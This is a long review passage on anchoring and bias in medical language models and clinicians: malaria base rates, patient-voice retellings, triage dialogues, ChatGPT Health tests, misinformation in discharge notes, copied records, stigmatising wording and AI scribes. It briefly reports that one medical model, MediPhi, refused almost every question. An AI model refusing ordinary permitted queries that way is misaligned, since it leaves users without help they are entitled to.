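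An 11% chance of malaria is much too high to ignore, even if a cold is more probable. A doctor should test when the odds of the disease exceed the harm of an unnecessary test divided by the harm of a missed case. At odds of about 1 to 8, testing is right if missing malaria is more than eight times as harmful as an unnecessary test, and it is surely far more harmful. Huits, Hamer and Libman (2026), in *Post-Travel Evaluation of the Ill Traveler*, a chapter of the US health agency's travel medicine handbook, advise doctors to rule out malaria in every patient who develops a fever after returning from an affected area. They describe falciparum malaria as an emergency that can quickly become fatal. Mendelson and colleagues recorded 11 deaths among almost 17,000 ill travellers, nine of them from malaria.

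One of the Belgian cases shows the danger of stopping at the more probable explanation. The patient saw his general practitioner after five days of shivering and weakness, and went home with paracetamol and no malaria test. Four days later, he arrived at the hospital with a fever and altered consciousness, and needed intensive care for severe malaria. In *Fever in the Returning Traveler*, a review for emergency doctors, Van Dessel, Vanbrabant and colleagues (2026) note that common infections cause most fevers after travel, but they still recommend a prompt blood test for anyone back from a malarial area. They also list a dry cough among the symptoms of malaria, so the cough is only weak evidence against malaria.

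It is therefore correct to suspect malaria in this man, but probably a mistake to name it as the most likely diagnosis. The participants and models had to pick one of four options, so the experiment could observe only whether they named malaria as most likely. In practice, a model might rank a respiratory infection first and also recommend a malaria test the same day, and few doctors would object to that answer.

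A single choice also doesn't show how far a model went wrong. A model that put malaria at 45% and a respiratory infection at 40% would give the same answer as one that was certain of malaria. The rate of 84.9% therefore measures how often the detail changed the top diagnosis, but a small overestimate of that diagnosis's probability in each case could be enough to produce it.

The evidence suggests that clinicians and models did not choose the salient diagnosis merely out of caution. For the clinicians' 157 choices of that diagnosis in cases with the added detail, the form recorded ruling out a serious disease as the reason for two, anchoring on a detail for 96, and judging the diagnosis most probable for 52. In the sample of model outputs, the text screen of the short explanations found language about risk in under 3% of answers to cases with the detail. Instructing the models to watch for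 serious disease raised that share to 31% and made them choose the salient diagnosis much more often, so they had not been that cautious without the instruction.

Malaria may also be an unusually awkward example for the study, because recent travel to Nigeria raises its probability from almost nothing to something substantial. A distant relative's illness or a particular job might barely change the odds of the diagnosis it brings to mind, so switching to that diagnosis would be a clearer mistake. It is likely that many of the switches were real errors, because the frontier models were nearly perfect on the 21 shared families without the detail and clinicians were more resistant to it. It is hard to say how many without repeating the calculation for each family.

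### The same facts in a patient's voice

The difficulty disappears if the change to a case carries no clinical evidence, because the right answer then stays exactly as probable as before. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) came close to making such a change to 1,000 US medical licensing questions. They had an LLM retell each question in the voices of a clinician, a patient with money and work troubles, and a patient who talks about family and tradition and uses bodily metaphors. They call the resulting loss of accuracy "narrative anchoring". This use of "anchoring" is broader than Tversky and Kahneman's because it doesn't require an early piece of information.

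All 12 models tested did worse with the patients' voices. Average accuracy fell from 63.5% for the clinical voice to 54.6% for the patient with money troubles and 53.1% for the other patient. One case describes frontotemporal dementia, which affects behaviour and language. The clinical version includes "no hallucinations", which the patient's version rewords as not seeing phantoms or spirits. Eight of 11 models chose the correct diagnosis from the clinical version. From the patient's version, eight of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, a disease known for the visual hallucinations that the patient had denied.

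Telling the models to ignore the patient's way of speaking narrowed the gap by just 14%, and only because accuracy on the clinical version fell. The base-rate instruction worked much better in the Mount Sinai experiment, perhaps because those models had interpreted the detail correctly and only needed to give it less weight. Giving a detail less weight does little to help a model that has misread "I do not see spirits" as a report of seeing them. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tests used different models and those in the voice study were small.

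A better remedy was to have the model rewrite the patient's account as a clinical summary and then answer from the summary alone. This halved the gap and raised accuracy on the patients' versions by 3.9 points. But 34% of the rewrites gave a numerical age the patient had not stated, and between a fifth and a third contained an invented vital sign, test result or dose. Singh and colleagues therefore want clinicians to be able to see the original account as well.

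In most hospitals, a nurse or doctor already does this rewriting. If the result carries over to real patients, a clinician who turns a rambling story into a plain list of findings improves the model's answer, as long as she leaves out nothing important.

Choudhury and Saha (2026), in *SDoH-Aware Narrative Anchoring Bias in Medical LLMs for Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support*, took 300 of the same cases and counted how often a model was right in one voice and wrong in another. For the largest of their three small models, this happened in about 32% of cases. A prompt warning against bias made no significant difference to accuracy. The 32% figure is harder to interpret than an average loss of accuracy because it may include random changes, which would mostly cancel out in the average that Singh and colleagues report. A model that gets only 56% of answers right is often close to guessing,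 so any rewording might change its choice. Without a second retelling in the clinical voice for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the 32% comes from the patient's manner of speaking.

### Knowing how much an answer should change

Retelling the same facts is a cleaner test of bias than adding a detail, because a pure retelling should not change the answer at all. The Mount Sinai design adds a detail, such as a trip to Nigeria, so for every case an evaluator needs prevalence data and must judge how much the detail should affect the answer. Nadkarni and Omar argue that their comparison does not depend on prevalence, because only the detail differs between the two versions. This is true of the size of the change, but whether the change is a mistake does depend on prevalence.

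In practice, however, the retellings differed from the clinical versions in more than voice. They were more than twice as long, and most added something that might be medically relevant, such as a home remedy or an exposure. The LLM that wrote them also ran at a setting that makes its text more varied. Singh and colleagues checked whether such differences explained the result. Three physicians who reviewed 100 of the questions found no missing or altered facts, and the accuracy gap was no larger where a retelling contained more additions. In 84 retellings that included the whole original question word for word, accuracy was still 6.8 points lower than with the clinical voice. The researchers still do not attribute the gap to voice alone. The cause of a change is much clearer in the Mount Sinai pairs, which differ by one sentence.

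Smaller alterations avoid both problems. MIT's *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes a study that altered patients' messages with typing errors, slang or gender-neutral pronouns, among other changes. Models became 7% to 9% more likely to suggest that patients manage the problem themselves. A typing error is almost no evidence of whether someone needs a doctor. Other additions, such as a relative's reassurance, are harder to classify because they may be based on something the relative has seen.

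These tests can't show whether a model responds properly to relevant evidence, and a model that ignored Nigeria would pass them. Pairs of similar details with different clinical value would test whether a model can use relevant details and discount irrelevant ones. For example, Van Dessel and colleagues note that most cities in Suriname are essentially free of malaria, but travel to the remote border areas carries a real risk. A good model should raise its estimated probability of malaria considerably for a patient who has been to the border and very little for one who stayed in the capital.

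## Emergency triage and the first thing said

A triage nurse first hears what the patient says is wrong, which clinicians call the chief complaint, and learns the rest through questions and measurements. The models in the Mount Sinai experiment were instead given the finished case. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested whether LLMs revise their judgement as a triage conversation goes on. Six models rated patients' urgency about as accurately from the first four turns as from the whole conversation.

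### Rating urgency from a growing transcript

The models used the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 that most US emergency departments use. Patients who need immediate life-saving treatment are level 1, and those who are at high risk, confused or in severe pain are level 2. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many kinds of resource the patient will need, such as blood tests, a scan or intravenous drugs. None means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more means level 3, or level 2 if the vital signs are dangerous. Mrs Hall needs blood tests, an X-ray and an intravenous drug, so she would be at least level 3, and level 2 if her oxygen saturation was below 92%. A nurse could choose the right level while suspecting the wrong cause, so triage accuracy doesn't fully measure diagnostic accuracy.

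Srirag and colleagues compared the models' levels with those in the patients' records, using a score called quadratic weighted kappa. It penalises each error by the square of its size, so calling a level 1 patient level 5 counts 16 times as much as calling her level 2. It then compares the total penalty with what chance would produce:

kappa = 1 − (total penalty ÷ penalty expected by chance)

Perfect agreement scores 1, and chance scores 0. A model that scores 0.4 still incurs 60% of the penalty expected by chance.

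The team started with 425 emergency department records, spread about equally across the five triage levels. Because privacy rules prevent researchers from accessing real triage conversations, the team used LLMs to turn each record into a dialogue of about 20 turns. The models being tested assigned a level after the first four turns, which cover the chief complaint, and again after each further quarter of the dialogue. They received the transcript afresh each time, so their earlier answers could not influence them. The table shows their kappa scores.

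| Model | Full record | First four turns | Whole dialogue | Whole dialogue without the first four turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 4 (E4B) | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 3.5 (27B) | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 3.5 (9B) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

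Every model did much worse with the dialogue than with the underlying record. The later turns did not help, and they lowered the two Qwen models' scores by more than chance would explain. Scores were higher on 50 dialogues that two emergency clinicians wrote (0.48 to 0.63 for the whole dialogue), but the later turns made no significant difference there either.

### Whether the opening acts as an anchor

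The team altered the simulated dialogues to find out which turns mattered. Deleting the opening lowered agreement by 0.03 to 0.21 at the first checkpoint, but by only 0.01 to 0.09 at the end. When the team moved the opening to the end of the dialogue instead, the final scores were within about 0.03 of the originals. Shuffling the turns lowered agreement mostly early in the dialogue. The final scores barely changed when the team shuffled the turns or deleted up to half of what followed the opening.

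Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the chief complaint, which fits the lack of improvement after the first four turns. But anchoring depends on order, and models given the whole dialogue did about as well on average with the complaint last as with it first. They seem to have relied more on the complaint's content than on its position. Some reliance on the complaint is correct, since the first two steps of the index depend mainly on it and the first vital signs.

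The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of order, because average agreement can stay the same while individual patients' triage levels change. Srirag and colleagues also cite Hager and colleagues, who found that the order of information affected models' diagnostic accuracy. Al Essa and colleagues found that it affected medical students' accuracy too.

The models could find facts in the later turns when the team asked. All six could use those turns alone to draft a chief complaint that resembled the recorded one, which may be why deleting the opening did so little harm. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 agreed on an average of 3.8 warning signs per level 1 dialogue and 1.8 per level 5 dialogue. Yet the other four models gave the correct level less probability as the transcript grew. By the end, the geometric mean of that probability had fallen to between a half and a sixth of its value after the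 opening.

Srirag and colleagues infer that models extract the evidence but fail to integrate it. This is plausible, but it combines results from different models. Only Claude and GPT looked for warning signs, and the probabilities came from the other four. The falling probability of the correct level may also reflect growing confidence in levels the models already favoured, since their agreement with the records changed much less. On the clinicians' dialogues, one of the four gave the correct level a higher probability by the end.

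The best evidence that the later turns contained useful information comes from three clinicians, who worked through the same 50 simulated dialogues as the models. At each checkpoint, both groups could either commit to a triage level or wait. The clinicians tended to wait longer and scored 0.89, 0.93 and 0.94, while the best model, the larger Gemma, scored 0.295. Committing early can't alone explain the gap, because the models did no better when they had to rate the whole dialogue.

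The size of the gap in a real department is less certain. Gemma scored 0.46 on all 425 whole dialogues, so either these 50 were harder for it or the option to wait lowered its score. The clinicians were co-authors with between three months and two years of emergency experience, and their agreement with the recorded levels is remarkably high. The simulators worked from records with a known level and may have written hints of it into the dialogue that the clinicians picked up and the models missed.

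The dialogues are least realistic for the sickest patients. Someone at level 1 may need help to breathe, and few such patients could answer a nurse's questions for 20 turns. A model might reasonably rate a patient who can hold a conversation as less urgent, which could partly explain why all six models underrated level 1 cases.

Switching reasoning off in the main runs does not explain the poor results. With reasoning on, all six models scored lower on the whole dialogue, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 0.35 to 0.29. A vote among the models would probably not help, because they agreed with one another (average kappa 0.73) far more than with the records.

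### A friend's opinion before the symptoms

People increasingly use chatbots to triage themselves, and may tell the chatbot what a friend thinks. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later, as reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They used 30 scenarios, each written with and without findings such as test results, and ran the resulting 60 vignettes under 16 conditions. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether the patient reported someone else's opinion, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". The opinion came straight after the patient's age and sex, before any symptoms.

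The tool recommended one of four levels of care: staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department. In half of the vignettes, physicians had judged two neighbouring levels acceptable. In these borderline cases, the advice differed from the tool's baseline answer in 8 of 240 responses without an opinion (3.3%) and 32 of 240 with one (13.3%). Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6).

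The odds calculated directly from these percentages are 8:232 and 32:208, a ratio of only about 4.5. The larger ratio comes from a statistical model in which Ramaswamy and colleagues estimated the effect within a single vignette, allowing some vignettes to be far more changeable than others. For example, if nine of ten vignettes never change and the tenth changes 25% of the time without an opinion and 75% of the time with one, the odds for that vignette go from 1:3 to 3:1, a ratio of 9. Across all ten, the rates are 2.5% and 7.5%, and the odds ratio is only 3.2. Both calculations are legitimate, but the rise of 10 percentage points better shows how often an opinion changed the advice.

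The abstract attributes the effect to friends and relatives who played symptoms down, but according to the methods, some of the opinions were false alarms, and the published analysis combines the two kinds. Only 21 of the 40 changes in advice were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 changes that accompanied an opinion, 30 stayed within the range the physicians had accepted.

Opinions had no significant effect in the clear-cut cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours or sooner. The tool recommended too little urgency in 13.4% of responses with an opinion and 17.9% without. In their reply to the journal's referees, Ramaswamy and colleagues explain that context can change the recommendation in a borderline case but has less effect when the clinical signs are strong. A good adviser following Bayes' rule would show the same pattern, because even weak evidence can decide between two nearly tied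 urgency levels, and a friend who has seen the patient may supply weak evidence. The result therefore shows that a friend's opinion influences the tool, but not that the tool gives it too much weight.

### The reply and the retests

Press coverage focused on another figure, that ChatGPT Health failed to send 52% of emergencies to the emergency department. That percentage comes from 64 responses about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The tool made no such error in another 128 responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. One referee also objected that 16 versions of a vignette are hardly 16 separate tests if most of the variations don't affect the answer.

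OpenAI told Pulse, a British news site for health professionals, that it welcomed independent research and continuously updates the model, but that the study did not reflect how people typically use the tool. Healthcare Brew (2026) quotes an earlier company statement that the tool "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment".

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined the objection about typical use. They could not access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they gave the same 60 vignettes to six other models. On the four emergency vignettes, the models recommended too little urgency in 17% of responses to the original prompt. When the team rewrote the cases as ordinary patient messages and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50%. When the models had to answer the same messages by choosing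 a letter, the rate was 21%.

The models therefore appeared to do worse on these emergencies when used more naturally, although much of the increase in errors may come from the scoring. Every free-text answer counted as an error told the patient to see a doctor the same day, which falls under "within 24 to 48 hours" on the scale. In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient was asked to check or report, so a patient who could reply might have been directed to the right care.

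This retest used only the baseline version of each vignette, without a friend's opinion, so it has no bearing on the odds ratio of 11.7. In a smaller experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested two models on all 16 versions of two emergency vignettes. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 7 of 16 versions of the asthma case and 9 of 16 versions of the ketoacidosis case, and its answers varied particularly when the prompt included the friend's opinion. Some models may therefore be open to influence even when the emergency is clear.

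In tests on other conditions, the error rate also varied by system. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. A chatbot's stated confidence is little help in spotting such errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the chatbots expressed high confidence in all 23 ratings that understated an emergency, and in 95.6% of ratings overall.

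### When the model can ask for more

The ChatGPT Health prompt told the tool to choose a triage level even if it would normally ask questions first. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 32 models that had to request the information they needed, one item at a time. The test used 20 difficult blood cancer cases, each split into three rounds, from the first appointment to the full laboratory work-up. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68% overall. On average, the models requested 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, which contained the genetic results that determine treatment. Models that requested more information tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.69), though this may be because more capable models do better at both.

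Braitsch and colleagues also report "pronounced diagnostic anchoring". Of 323 diagnoses that were not fully correct in the first round, 212 (66%) were still not fully correct in the last. But anchoring should also have preserved correct diagnoses, and 156 of the 307 that were fully correct at first (51%) had become wrong or incomplete by the end, mainly because the last round required more precision. In one case, most models correctly identified a bone marrow disorder and then correctly updated it to acute leukaemia, but they received only partial credit because they left out the exact subtype. They failed to use late evidence fully, as in the triage dialogues, but they had not stuck with the wrong disease.

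Models also differed greatly in how often they corrected their initial errors. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its errors, while Qwen3 Next corrected one of 14. Another LLM checked 1,008 of the models' written chains of reasoning for biases and other faults, and found one in only 8.8% of them. Anchoring was the most common bias, but the LLM found no bias or other fault in the reasoning behind most of the missed diagnoses.

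*CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested a problem closer to Mrs Hall's, in which a patient has several conditions at once. An LLM asked a simulated patient up to 20 questions and then listed all its diagnoses. None of the six models named the exact set of conditions in more than 10% of interviews, even with instructions not to stop at one diagnosis. The patients were artificial combinations of separately described diseases, and real combinations may be easier or harder to recognise.

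To isolate the effect of the opening, the team created patients with two equally severe conditions and ran each interview twice, opening with the findings of a different condition each time. GPT-5.6 found the condition whose findings came first about twice as often as the other one. Each condition came first in one of the two interviews, so differences in how hard they were to diagnose cannot explain the result. This is stronger evidence for an effect of order than the shuffled triage dialogues. However, the model was given the opening findings and had to ask for the rest, so the effect may come from its choice of questions as well as from the weight it gave to early evidence.

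Asking more questions did not solve the problem. When the team made GPT-5.6 continue for 20 questions, it found an average of 1.3 conditions in patients with two and 1.9 in patients with four. The extra questions mostly added wrong diagnoses. The model also missed conditions when it had the patient's full record. Kesmen and colleagues suggest that it may treat evidence for one diagnosis as evidence against the others. Physicians who test less for a clot because a triage note mentions heart failure may be making the same mistake.

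GPT-5.6 did somewhat better when the opening included symptoms that both conditions could explain. With two such symptoms, it found the second condition in 51% of interviews, compared with 37% when the symptoms belonged only to the first. It named both conditions in 32% of interviews, compared with 27%. Both of Mrs Hall's conditions could explain her breathlessness, but "history of heart failure, off tablets, query flare-up" points to only one of them.

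## False statements carried in discharge notes

Suppose Mrs Hall goes home with a discharge summary that says "acute heart failure". The summary records what the hospital found and what should happen next. Her family doctor will read it, and any model the doctor consults may read it too. In a 2026 benchmark in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues at Mount Sinai tested how readily 20 models accept a false statement in such a document.

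The false statements came from three sources. Two physicians added one made-up recommendation to each of a set of real discharge notes. Physicians also selected 140 health myths from Reddit and validated 300 invented clinical scenarios that contained misinformation. The basic prompt in *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* asked the model to identify medically incorrect or fabricated information, which warned it that the text might contain errors. One altered note told a patient with bleeding from oesophagitis, an inflamed gullet, to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms". Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that several models treated this as ordinary medical guidance.

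Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the models accepted 46.1% of the false claims in the discharge notes, 8.9% of the Reddit myths, and few of the false claims in the invented scenarios. Across all three sources, they accepted about 32%.

The team then repeated the prompts with ten kinds of bad argument. Most of these lowered the models' acceptance of false claims or had little effect. For example, adding that many people supported a claim lowered acceptance by almost 20 percentage points. But adding that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed the claim made the models accept more of the false statements in discharge notes and scenarios, though it made little difference for the Reddit myths.

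GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims. The worst rate was 63.6%, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training, averaged above 45%, and those with more than 30 billion were mostly below 25%. Models with extra medical training did consistently worse than general ones, according to a commentary reposted in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted none of the claims, but only because it refused to answer almost every question.

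GPT-4o's good result is surprising because the model was among the most easily swayed in the Stanford and Microsoft study and in the tests by Lim and colleagues. The most likely explanation is that Omar prompted the model to look for errors, whereas in the other experiments a user pressed for a wrong answer. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model that spots false statements on request will resist them during other tasks.

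### A false recommendation and a wrong diagnosis

Eyal Klang, who co-led the benchmark, concludes that a claim's wording affects these models more than its correctness does. The comparison between sources is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because each source contained different claims. The Reddit myths included one about rectal garlic, while cold milk is an old home remedy for heartburn and much easier to believe. The invented scenarios were meant to be clinically realistic, yet the models rarely accepted the false claims in them. A better test would put the same claim in both a discharge note and a Reddit post. Even then, some extra trust in the note would be reasonable, since hospital doctors are right more often than anonymous posters.

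The benchmark is also an indirect test of diagnostic momentum. A model can reject cold milk as a treatment for bleeding using general medical knowledge alone. But "acute heart failure" is a sensible diagnosis that is wrong for Mrs Hall, and only her own findings, such as the aching calf that nobody recorded, could reveal the error. A wrong diagnosis is therefore probably harder to detect than the false recommendations were, although the benchmark did not test this.

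The models also only judged statements, so the acceptance rates don't show how often a false recommendation would have changed a patient's care. Each model read a false statement once, whereas diagnostic momentum builds as a label passes from one clinician to the next. The endorsement by a senior clinician comes closest to momentum, because it added authority to a claim without adding any findings. A senior doctor's opinion is some evidence, but here it made the models worse at judging statements they could often judge correctly without it.

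### How a label stays in the record

A wrong diagnosis in a real record may be years old, unlike the false recommendations, which were new to the notes. Doctors often begin today's note by copying yesterday's. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) examined 104 million notes on almost two million patients at the University of Pennsylvania's health system. They counted text as duplicated if a run of ten words had already appeared in the same patient's notes. They found that 50.1% of all text was duplicated, and 45.9% of the duplicated text came from a different author.

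The duplicated share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Some of that rise may be an artefact, because the collection began in 2015 and the earliest notes had few previous notes to match. Templates also account for some of the repetition. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* reports that at another academic centre, templates produced 55.9% of the text in outpatient notes in 2018 and copying produced 14.7%.

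Copying is more common in intensive care, where doctors write a long note on every patient every day. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, found that the copied share of trainee doctors' notes at one US unit rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022. A reviewer then compared the copied text in 173 notes with orders, scans and drug records. Nearly half the notes contained another author's text, and 86% had at least one error. One note still described a patient's oxygen measurement as improved and a heart drug as being stopped, although the measurement had since fallen and staff had restarted the drug.

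Of the errors, outdated statements like this most resemble a diagnosis that nobody has revised, and they were more common in notes with more copied text. But they made up only 58 of the 521 errors. Most of the others were omissions, where the copied text didn't include something staff had done. A doctor typing from scratch might have left it out too. Grattan and colleagues did not assess whether any of the errors harmed a patient.

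Copying also has a good purpose. Steinkamp and colleagues argue that clinicians do it to keep important facts visible in a record too long for anyone to read. Mrs Hall does have a history of heart failure, and her next doctor should know. But clinicians can copy errors as easily as facts, and correcting one copy leaves the others in place. In *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, clinicians admit that they sometimes forget to update what they have copied.

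A diagnosis can also persist without being copied. Most records have a problem list, a standing list of the patient's diagnoses, and an entry generally stays there until someone removes it. A doctor who doubts a colleague's entry may hesitate to delete it. A referral letter takes the diagnosis to another clinic, where the reader may be unable to see the notes it was based on. These routes are plausible, but the copying studies did not measure them or count how many of the repeated diagnoses were wrong.

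### Wording that changes the next decision

Remarks about the patient's character also persist. *Disparities in Documentation*, an analysis of 12,238 encounters, found that negative descriptions such as "noncompliant" were twice as likely as positive ones to reappear in later encounters. Such descriptions can affect treatment even if the diagnosis is correct.

In *Effects of Stigmatizing Language on Trainees’ Clinical Decision-Making in Substance Use Disorders* (2025), Sheth, Wilson and colleagues randomly gave 366 medical students either a neutral or a stigmatising description of the same patient in opioid withdrawal. Students who read the stigmatising version chose less effective treatment on average. The effect was small; the wording explained about 1.3% of the variation in their choices.

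*Deadly Stigma* (Singh, 2026) uses real hospital records to compare patients just above and just below the body mass index at which the record displays the word "obese". Their health is practically the same, but those just above the threshold receive less diagnostic effort and are more likely to die in hospital. Stigmatising language in the notes is also more common just above the threshold, among the same clinicians who account for the extra deaths. The displayed label could be influencing both the care and the notes, so the study is better evidence about the effect of labels than about the effect of what a colleague writes.

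Huang, Zhou and colleagues tested models in *Artificial Intolerance* (2026). They wrote neutral vignettes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread pain. They reworded parts of each to doubt, blame or malign the patient, but kept the vital signs and test results the same. For example, a man "still has 10/10 pain" in the neutral version but "is insisting" on it in the doubtful one.

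All nine models shifted towards less intensive treatment when the note contained stigmatising language. One such sentence was enough for a statistically significant change, and more sentences increased the effect. Doubt about the patient's symptoms affected treatment most, especially in fibromyalgia, for which no test can confirm what the patient reports. The patient's name, age, sex and race had far less influence than the wording. More reasoning before the answer reduced the effect but did not remove it. Having the model first rewrite the note in neutral language helped less.

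Some of the shift may be legitimate, because not every pair differed only in tone. One stigmatising version reads "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early", while the neutral one reads "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed". These describe different levels of opioid use, and a careful prescriber would respond to the difference. The scoring also gave the most points to the most comprehensive treatment, which is not always the best. The doubtful wording about pain is a better test of tone, although a model might still reasonably infer from it that a doctor who had examined the patient was sceptical.

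### When a model drafts the note

Many clinics now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, and hospitals use LLMs to summarise records. If a later model reads what an earlier one wrote, a tentative diagnosis could be stated more firmly in each version without anyone examining the patient again. Researchers have measured parts of this process separately, but have only inferred its effect over the course of a real patient's care.

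False statements can enter a note when an AI scribe drafts it. In a trial described in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff surveyed had seen a scribe invent or misstate facts. Some noticed a tendency towards particular diagnoses, and one medical officer wrote that it "jumped to conclusions that were not my own". These are staff impressions, not a count of errors. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* reports that, in simulated consultations with 20 interpreting errors, one scribe carried 11 into the note and another carried 12.

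Next, the question mark can disappear when a model summarises or rewrites a note. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) collected 1,200 clinical documents and labelled 9,184 statements by how certain they were, from firm denials to conditions that someone merely wanted to check. Signs of the least committed statements included "query" and "?", which Mrs Hall's nurse and physician both used. Three models then summarised the documents for another clinician or rewrote them for patients. Without special instructions, they kept the original level of certainty less than half the time. About two in five statements became definite, so "possible pneumonia" might become "pneumonia". Telling the models to preserve uncertainty did not fully prevent this.

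The statements behind the two-in-five figure included firm denials, so the figure is not quite the rate at which tentative diagnoses become definite. Du and colleagues marked the statements with an automatic method, which two reviewers judged correct for 82% of those they checked.

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, used the records of 300 hospital stays. They had one model insert an unsupported diagnosis into an existing note, worded as an open possibility. A second model then read the whole record and summarised the stay. The unsupported diagnosis appeared in 24.6% of the summaries when it was a condition that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was not, though chance could explain the difference. Standard quality measures did not detect the additions.

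A clinician reviewed 24 of these cases and thought only 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported. Seven of the 14 reached the summary, and the clinician rated five of those as likely to prompt unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. A diagnosis can therefore do harm even while still marked as possible.

In this experiment, the second model stated the added diagnosis as confirmed in at most 0.6% of cases, a far more reassuring result than Du's. The tasks may explain the difference. Liu's team looked for a single diagnosis that the first model had clearly presented as unresolved, while Du's models had to shorten or simplify documents with many hedged statements. Du's models were also older.

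The disagreement matters a great deal over several rewritings. Suppose that each new version is based only on the last one and never drops the diagnosis. If 40% of tentative diagnoses become definite each time, the share that is definite after three rewritings is:

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%

In Liu's experiment, roughly 3% of the uncertain diagnoses that the second model repeated were restated as definite. At that rate, only about 9% would be definite after three rewritings. Real records would not match either calculation exactly, because a summary often drops a doubtful diagnosis, as most of Liu's did, but the original note stays in the chart, where the next model can read it.

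Liu and colleagues tested only one round, on old records from before hospitals used LLMs, with artificial additions. They also tested the effect of AI summaries accumulating in a chart. When these summaries made up half of the record, the second model's summary was about half a point less accurate, on a five-point scale, than when copied human text took up the same space. Rewording the copied text with a model did not reduce accuracy, so the loss seems to come from the content of the AI summaries rather than from a model having written them.

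Training new models on AI-written notes poses a separate danger. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) found that doing this repeatedly made models lose rare conditions and become falsely confident. The loop in a patient's chart, by contrast, could occur even if the model never changes.

Neither Du's experiment nor Liu's included the clinician who is supposed to check an AI draft. That clinician could restore a missing question mark, but could also add a new slant. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, compared 66,297 sections of AI-drafted notes with the versions that clinicians signed. Terms from a list of stigmatising language appeared in 21.4% of the draft sections and 24.0% of the signed ones. Many of these terms are harmless in context. "Control" made up a third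 of the mentions in the drafts, and the list includes "failure", which presumably picks up patients with heart failure. But clinicians added "apparently" 853 times, which can cast doubt on what a patient said.

AI scribes might also weaken one of the older ways labels persist. Grattan and colleagues suggest that scribes could reduce the need for copying, because they can draft today's note from today's conversation. If Mrs Hall mentioned her calf at her next appointment, the note might include it. But a scribe that also drew on her old chart might repeat the label "acute heart failure" from it.

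## Whether the clinician or the model gives an opinion first

Suppose Mrs Hall's family doctor asks a model for a second opinion on the discharge summary. If the doctor includes her own diagnosis in the question, the model may repeat it, but if she asks before making up her mind, she may adopt the model's answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared these two orders among 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine.

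### A trial of both orders

The team customised GPT-4 with standing instructions to analyse each case independently, then set out where it agreed and disagreed with the physician and criticise both views. Physicians had an hour to work through up to six vignettes drawn from real but unpublished cases.

In the model-first group, 27 physicians pasted in the case and read the model's analysis before answering. In the model-second group, 43 physicians first answered using conventional resources such as Google and PubMed. They then pasted in the case and their answers, read the model's response, and revised or kept their answers.

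Two graders scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing where it came from. The scale covered three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps.

| Source of the answer | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians, model second | 82% |
| Physicians, model first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

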